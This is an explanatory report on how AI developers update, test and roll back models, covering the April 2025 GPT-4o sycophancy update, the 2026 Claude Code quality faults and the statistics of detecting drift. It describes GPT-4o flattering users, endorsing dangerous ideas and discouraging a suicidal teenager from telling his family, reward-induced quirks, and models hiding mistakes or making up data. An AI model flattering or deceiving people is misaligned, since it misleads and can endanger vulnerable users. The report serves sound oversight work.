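The evidence on rollback carries over best, since OpenAI needed only about a day to restore GPT-4o's earlier weights. But the old behaviour returns in full only if the surrounding software is also the same as before. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model whose behaviour changed although the researchers had fixed its version. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its answers, but when the researchers later tried to recreate that behaviour by requesting maximum effort, it reasoned before all of them. They concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". A developer that wants a dependable rollback should therefore save the prompt and settings along with the weights.

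### Limiting regressions during retraining

Developers can also train a new model to stay close to the old one, usually by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. Echterhoff and colleagues gave the new model an extra round of training on each task. They trained it to imitate the old model's prediction wherever it predicted the next piece of text wrongly, and to keep to its own earlier predictions everywhere else.

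For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method reduced negative flips by about 40% on one test and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It worked best when the two models were about equally accurate, so it suits frequent, modest updates. It achieved little when the old model was much weaker. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it prevented only 2% of the negative flips on maths problems and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

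The method needs training examples with known right answers, so it can't easily protect qualities such as tact or honesty in open conversation. It can also carry over the old model's biases, as its inventors acknowledge, which is a problem when the update is meant to correct them.

Other techniques need more computing resources to run. Combining the answers of several models reduces negative flips, but the developer has to keep all of them in memory. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises another approach, which sets a maximum negative flip rate, even zero, and trains the new model to approximate it. Sheng and Lu's method sends risky questions back to the old model. When it sent back 10% of questions in three trials, accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, did not change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The results were mixed because the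 old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

### Which parts carry over

Most of the software evidence applies to the harness. A company with good automated tests can probably change its tools and filters every week, provided it also checks how the model behaves with the changes.

Staged rollouts, quick rollbacks and making one change at a time remain useful for updates to weights and system prompts. The experience of Mozilla and Facebook carries over only in part. Both released more often without losing quality because their checks could keep up, but a model's developer has weaker checks for the faults that matter most. DORA's failure rates are even less useful here, since they count only the failures that somebody noticed and fixed.

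The main difference from software is that even a small change to a language model needs a full test. An engineer who edits one part of a program can concentrate on testing that part and whatever depends on it, but after even a brief round of training, a model's developer has to test everything again, including behaviour it never meant to change. A small update to the weights therefore takes about as much work to test properly as a large one, which favours making fewer updates unless the developer can automate nearly all of the testing.

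## What happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and what does it show?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad or dangerous ideas. The company had expected the change to be "fairly subtle". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post that OpenAI published on 29 April. On 2 May the company published a longer post about how it had built and reviewed the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and added details that the company had left out.

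### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI's engineers had been working on several improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. They built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic.

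By both accounts, the use of feedback was an important cause. The update added a new reward signal, a score that guides post-training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

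An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer gets 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the honest answer. If the ratings carry 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the ratings' weight could therefore both pass when tested separately and still produce a sycophantic model together.

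OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years, so Willison was surprised that it had apparently never used them this way before. If it hadn't, the April update added a new kind of training signal, which is a larger change than "subtle" suggests.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its posts describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

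### The review before launch

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. They covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations. The ones that could block a launch mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It checked for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, only in models that might be at the frontier of ability.

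None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on tests but had not finished them. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company had not run the right tests and so didn't know that the model wasn't behaving as the company intended.

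OpenAI then A/B tested the handful of versions that scored best for intelligence and safety with small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves well. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's sources remember a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

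The two accounts would justify different criticisms of OpenAI. If the testers reported only a vague unease, OpenAI's mistake was to give too little weight to a hunch. If they had named the problem, OpenAI had a specific warning it could have checked, for example by having people score a few hundred of HH's answers for flattery. Either way, the company launched HH because users in the A/B tests had liked it, and it later called that decision "the wrong call".

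### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout, and Sam Altman praises the new version's "intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI watches early use while complaints spread online |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | It changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
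| Monday 28 April | It begins returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version by morning, and paying users are due to follow that day |

Many of the best-known examples came from people who were joking or testing the model. When one user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000. It also praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that it had reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. These screenshots don't show how often the model behaved this way, or whether anybody acted on its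 advice. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern, writing that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

Altman seems to have noticed the flattery almost immediately. By 26 April he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters people, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI had published a short description of the update but no detailed list of changes. It had previously said that it lacked good research methods for tracking and describing subtle improvements at scale. A company that has trouble describing how a new version differs from the old one will also find it hard to decide what to test.

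Some businesses received the update too. The Decoder noted that one option in the API always pointed to ChatGPT's newest model, so software that used it switched automatically. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 to developers who wanted a more stable model.

OpenAI took about two days to decide that the update was bad and two more to remove it. In 2026, it took 25 days to restore GPT-5.2's Extended thinking setting, even though changing a setting is much simpler than replacing a model. The most likely reason for the difference is that users can easily notice flattery and share screenshots of it, but may never notice that a model is thinking for slightly less time than before.

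### Why the A/B test favoured the fault

OpenAI trained HH partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted those ratings in its A/B tests. The tests were therefore not an independent check on the training, since HH was likely to get good ratings whether it had become more useful or only more flattering.

Choosing among several versions probably made the flattery worse. If some versions flatter more than others and people reward flattery, the best-liked version will tend to be one of the most flattering. OpenAI has not published how its versions differed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

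Return visits are also ambiguous. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people also come back to things that are bad for them. In a month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from late 2024, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but either way a rise in daily use is poor evidence that an update is good for people.

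Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 participants would include about 70 such people. If an update made all 70 worse and they all switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. They might also keep giving a thumbs-up, because a person with a delusion may be pleased that the chatbot affirms it.

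Most users may well have preferred HH, as the test indicated, despite the hostile public reaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not have been typical. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, and VentureBeat reported that they found it useful for brainstorming. If most users did prefer HH, a bigger or longer test of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

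OpenAI made better use of A/B tests before launching GPT-5. In early tests, it randomly sampled responses from real conversations and measured how many were sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's main chat model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less often among paying users. An A/B test can reveal a harmful trait that users enjoy, but only if the developer already suspects the trait and measures it directly.

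Commercial pressure continued after the tests improved. Four employees told the newspaper that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his announcement included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### What the rollback left in place

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in science, maths and coding. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", which was probably true in comparison with HH.

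A mild fault that lasts for months can do as much harm as a severe one that lasts a few days. HH was fully deployed for about four days. GPT-4o then remained the default model for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. If the restored version was a twenty-fifth as harmful as HH per day, it did as much harm over those 100 days as HH did in four. The restored version had also been in use for about a month before HH.

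OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for either HH or GG, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the rollback helped. CNN (2025) asked the restored version whether the user was a god, and it answered that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity, which is reassuring but is only one answer. The tests for GPT-5 are better evidence. In them, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). The falls of 69% and 75% in real conversations imply that GPT-4o was still sycophantic three to four times as often as GPT-5. However, OpenAI may have changed the restored GPT-4o between April and August. It had also trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so the gap in test scores probably overstates GPT-5's advantage somewhat.

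Outside researchers also found an improvement, but a smaller one. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the models in the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in simulated conversations with troubled users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with 102 other models by counting how many points in each answer supported or opposed what the user was inclined to do. About 73% of the other models were less sycophantic than GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were on average. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

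OpenAI also changed the system prompt of the version it restored. It later acknowledged that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than changes to post-training, and Jang considered them too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully. More recent evidence supports her. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models with a prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy. All eight became less sycophantic but also more often withheld support that the user deserved. GPT-6 Astra did so in 15.5% of the relevant scenarios, up from 0.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 41.8%, up from 5.5%. A quick change to the prompt is a sensible emergency measure, but it can cause a new regression while fixing the first.

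### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and explained how to tie a noose. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the case would put chatbots' sycophancy before a jury.

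Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, so the April update can't have started the pattern. Other cases also concern GPT-4o in general. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. If the plaintiffs are right, GPT-4o did serious harm before OpenAI released HH and after it rolled HH back. The lawsuits are therefore weak evidence about what HH did in four days, but they give strong reason not to assume that the rollback ended the problem.

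On 12 June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records become public, they may show how much return visits counted in decisions like the one to launch HH. In October, eight states sued OpenAI. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. These allegations are for the courts to decide, and OpenAI says the flattery was an accident.

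### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI didn't promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up ratings, though it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

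OpenAI has the best record on testing. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and three months later it published sycophancy results for GPT-5. When it retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise distress, it published an addendum to the system card comparing the new version with the one from August. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for that update and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. A Georgetown Law critique of the company's figures on users in distress objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or committed to updating them regularly, and had warned that future figures might not be comparable. This would make it hard for outsiders to notice if a later update undid the gains.

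There is less evidence about whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour problems. The o4-mini update that it withdrew in June 2025 had already reached users when automated monitoring detected the fault. The monitoring worked, but the checks before launch had missed the fault a month after OpenAI promised to improve them. The clearest case of a blocked launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026). Astra was a major release, so its cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a routine update because a few testers thought it felt off.

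OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. Its June 2025 notice about the new voice mode had a section on known limitations, as promised. But its release notes have no entry for the launch of the faulty o4-mini update, only for its withdrawal. They describe the January 2026 cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time in an entry dated 4 February, more than three weeks after the change. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style or personality of its Instant models, the same kind of change as the April 2025 update, and none of the notices mentions a known limitation in how the model behaves.

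The release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 don't mention a volunteer test phase either, although OpenAI may have run one without announcing it there. OpenAI did become more open about some failures. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future.

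### Two readings of the case

Supporters of frequent updates can argue that their approach worked. Real use exposed the fault within days, OpenAI had an earlier version ready, and the company used what it learned to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. Willison compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage. Iterative deployment is supposed to produce this kind of learning. OpenAI also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it could hardly have discovered without users.

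A slower schedule would not by itself have prevented the fault. OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy, so running them for three months instead of a few weeks would not have revealed it. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to finish its sycophancy tests or investigate what its testers had noticed. OpenAI explained its decision by saying it had trusted the A/B results, and it did not blame a deadline. It could have made the same mistake with a yearly release.

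Critics can reply that real use taught OpenAI little about HH that its own staff had not already noticed. According to the newspaper, the Model Behavior team had identified the flattery before launch. The public reaction mainly made the problem impossible to ignore, and OpenAI got that reaction by exposing hundreds of millions of people to the model, with little warning and without their agreement to take part in a test. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the episode was far more than a problem of training methods.

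People also discovered the problem quickly because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, wrote that people noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". GG supports his point, since it was less blatant and stayed in use for about a month before OpenAI replaced it with something worse. Altman and his colleagues had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, but the company did not realize how widespread such conversations were.

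The critics have the better argument about this launch, but their argument counts less against frequent updates than it first appears to. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, about one every ten weeks, which is slower than Firefox's six-week schedule. The April update also combined several changes, including a new reward signal. If OpenAI had released that signal alone, the other changes could not have added to its effect, and OpenAI would have known what to remove if the model had still become sycophantic. The March update shows the problem with combining changes even more clearly, because OpenAI kept a version it knew was too flattering because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths and coding.

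The case is strongest as evidence against releasing an update to everyone within two days. OpenAI tested HH on a small number of users, then went straight to a full release. If it had stopped at 5% of users for the same four days, total exposure would have been a twentieth as large. The company would very likely still have received complaints, since 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users was 25 million people.

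## Can many small updates add up to harm that no single test shows?

People noticed the GPT-4o update within days because it changed everyone's chatbot at once, in one obvious way. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three less noticeable mistakes in Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software, and did not finish reversing them until 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces weeks of complaints to these mistakes.

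| Change | In place | Days | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| A prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

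In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the tool sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. The company's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it announced the change inside the product. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

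The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can check why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour or more. Instead, a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with hardly any record of its reasons and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also used up people's allowances faster, which Anthropic believes explains a separate set of complaints about usage limits.

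The third change was a line in the system prompt that told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy, and released it the same day as that model. A user whose results got worse that week might reasonably have blamed the new model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, none of the three changes affected the models' weights.

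### Why the faults looked like one vague decline

The first two faults overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second ended. A user who had raised the effort setting by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while one who kept the default settings and often left sessions idle for long periods would have had two faults at once in late March. To Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad but inconsistent degradation.

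Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, or reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the tool. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

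On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She argued that the model's estimated depth of reasoning had fallen sharply since February, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*. The symptoms she described closely match the faults that Anthropic later confirmed, but the dates don't quite fit, because the first of the three changes came on 4 March. Either her estimate also reflected something other than reasoning depth, or the decline had another cause that Anthropic has not identified.

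### What the reviews and tests missed

The bug that deleted reasoning got through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different version from the public one. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to reproduce: an internal experiment, and a change to how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

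Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he had 11 of them open when he read this, and estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. A tester who starts a fresh session for every test will miss a fault that appears only in idle sessions, even if users like Willison could run into it all day.

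The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic could have run that evaluation before launch but had not. It also found that the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the limit alone might not have been enough.

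Anthropic promised several remedies:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public has.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less intelligent will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
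- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. With that context, Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic tested it on the original change, though Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures are sensible responses to what went wrong. Only the waiting periods and gradual rollouts are likely to slow updates down, and Anthropic didn't promise to make fewer changes.

### Searching for a cause among many changes

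OpenAI had gone through a similar search six months earlier. Users began complaining about Codex, its coding tool, around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product statistics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller problems but no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Repeatedly summarising a long conversation to save space lowered the quality of the work. A bug in under 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also tested successive versions of the tool and two months of prompt changes, and none had caused a regression.

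To narrow the search, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so nobody can have tested more than a tiny fraction of them. Users had also been connecting more of their own tools to Codex, which may have made its results worse even where OpenAI had changed nothing.

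Coding tools change so often that overlapping faults are hard to avoid. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) counted 494 releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and late August 2026, about six a week. They captured the instructions and tool descriptions that five coding agents send to their models, and found that 29% of releases changed them. Most of those edits were small, but for each agent, five to ten releases accounted for half of the edited text. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later.

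For the four agents with public source code, Paixão and colleagues found that only 48% of the edits came with an explanation of why the instructions themselves had changed. An engineer tracing a regression months later would often have to guess what an edit was supposed to do.

### How small a change a test can detect

Each of the Claude Code faults was big enough for somebody to notice. *Drift* is a gradual movement in behaviour over many updates, each of them too small to attract notice, and it is harder to detect because small differences disappear in the random variation between answers. A common rule of thumb gives the number of conversations that a test needs:

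> conversations in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here p is the average rate of bad replies in the two versions, and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

Suppose 5% of a model's replies are bad. If an update raises this to 10%, the average across the two versions is 7.5%, and the test needs about 440 conversations with each. If the update raises it only to 5.5%, the test needs about 32,000 with each. A difference a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many conversations, or somewhat fewer here because the average rate is lower.

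Suppose ten updates each raise the rate by half a point, and the developer compares each version with the one before it, using 440 new conversations per version. Each test has about a 5% chance of flagging the rise, so all ten updates pass in roughly 60% of cases. A single update that raised the rate by all five points would pass only 20% of the time.

The 3% drop at Anthropic was also hard to detect by this standard. The company hasn't published the scores, but if the model's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, then by the formula, detecting the drop would take about 3,800 attempts with each prompt. Testing both prompts on the same questions reduces that number, because some of the variation comes from the questions.

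A well-designed test can still detect fairly small shifts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first compared a model with itself to measure how much two sets of answers differ by chance, and could then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge that scored it, so asking more questions helped more than improving the judge would have.

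Overall scores can hide drift, just as they hide larger regressions. In a preliminary run of the same study, an overall score across seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* similarly found that one component of a hosted model's bias halved in about two months while a related one stayed exactly the same. But testing each behaviour separately produces more false alarms. A developer that checks 20 behaviours at each of 26 updates a year runs 520 tests, and at the 5% level about 26 of them will signal a change that didn't happen. After a dozen false alarms, staff may investigate later alarms less carefully.

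### When small changes point the same way

Small changes add up to a large one only if most of them go in the same direction. If each of ten updates randomly raises or lowers the rate of bad replies by half a point, the total change is typically about 1.6 points (half a point times the square root of ten). If all ten raise it, the total is 5 points. So drift is most likely where something favours the same kind of change every time, such as a reward based on what users like.

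OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI measured the increase but didn't find it alarming. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality had scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or similar creatures.

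The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says this happened because the model wrote some of the examples used in its later training, so a rewarded quirk could become more common with each round of training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit.

OpenAI could detect this by counting a word across millions of conversations, but it struggled to decide whether a small, charming oddity was worth investigating. The case also shows that drift isn't confined to small updates, because the habit grew from one named version to the next. A company that released only twice a year could pass on the same quirk if it kept the same reward and reused the model's own writing.

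Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the coding tool Qwen Code with the same model. Each release attempted 50 real programming problems twice. The success rate fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant trend, but the tool became more expensive to run, because the amount of text the model processed per task rose by more than 70% between the earliest releases and the latest. The developers had expanded the instructions, which the tool resends at every turn, and the newer releases also took 18% more turns.

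This drift included some large jumps. In one release, the amount of text processed rose 52% in a day, with no change in the success rate. The release still passed all the project's automated tests, because none of them measured how much text was processed. The study is less conclusive about quality. Judging by how often a release's two attempts at the same problem disagreed, 100 attempts could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between any two releases.

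An update can also expose a problem that an earlier one created. In the study of disposition drift, researchers trained a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice. But when the researchers switched off its reasoning, the answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A developer could therefore retrain a model, find nothing wrong, and months later expose the damage by shortening its reasoning to save time. Anthropic and OpenAI both shortened reasoning in early 2026, though there is no evidence that this exposed hidden drift. The experiment used a small model (9 billion parameters) and deliberately bad data, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary updates.

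Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed without knowing what the change did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 hosted models for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its next piece of text. It identified 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. Thirty-four involved models with public weights, so the result mostly concerns the companies that host such models. Two of these companies declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

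### Small risks repeated many times

A schedule can become riskier even if no behaviour drifts, simply because each update is another chance for something to go wrong. If every update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance that 50 updates introduce at least one is

> 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To keep that chance at 10%, the developer would have to reduce the risk of each update to about 0.2%, a tenth of what it was. A safety standard that seems strict for one release can therefore allow far too much risk over a year of weekly releases.

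Releasing less often reduces only some of this risk. If the 2% comes from the act of releasing, two releases a year would carry a combined risk of about 4%. If it comes from the changes themselves, as the faults in the first part of the harm formula do, combining 50 changes into two releases leaves the total at 64% unless the developer also tests them better. The calculation also treats the updates as independent. If a developer's tests all miss the same kind of fault, such faults may get through repeatedly, and the damage can accumulate.

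### Comparing each version with an older one

A developer that compares each update only with the previous version lowers its standard slightly every time it accepts a small loss. Statisticians who study drug trials call the result bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses disease. They allowed an update if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and made neither more than 5 points worse.

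In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was within the limit, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the software's sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

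| What each update had to match | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed the slow decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented the decline but failed in the second simulation, because software that had improved a lot could then lose much of the gain and still beat the original. Only the comparison with every approved version worked in both simulations, though it delayed good updates. In a simulation where the proposals improved quickly, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with this comparison and 77.1% when updates had to match only the latest version.

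In the earlier example of ten half-point rises, comparing the latest version with the original, still using 440 conversations per version, has about a one-in-three chance of detecting the combined rise after five updates and an 80% chance after ten. That is much better than testing each update alone, but by then users have already had several worse versions.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes a model's decisions:

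> D = the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different kinds of response

The kinds of response might be answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be right to refuse, but it identifies requests that somebody should inspect. D can't detect an answer that has become wrong or more flattering, because both versions still answered. It also requires an older version to compare against. If each of ten updates changes the response to 1% of requests, the tenth version may differ from the original on anywhere from 0% to 10% of requests.

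*RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of questions and a new set. The fixed set makes versions comparable over time, but a developer that keeps adjusting its model to do well on those questions may stop learning much from them. The AI judge that scores the answers has to stay the same too. If the developer updates the judge, it should rescore the old version's answers with the new judge, or it may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

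Comparing each update with one fixed version can also miss flaws already present in the version the developer chose. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was already too flattering, so an update that matched it would have been too flattering as well.

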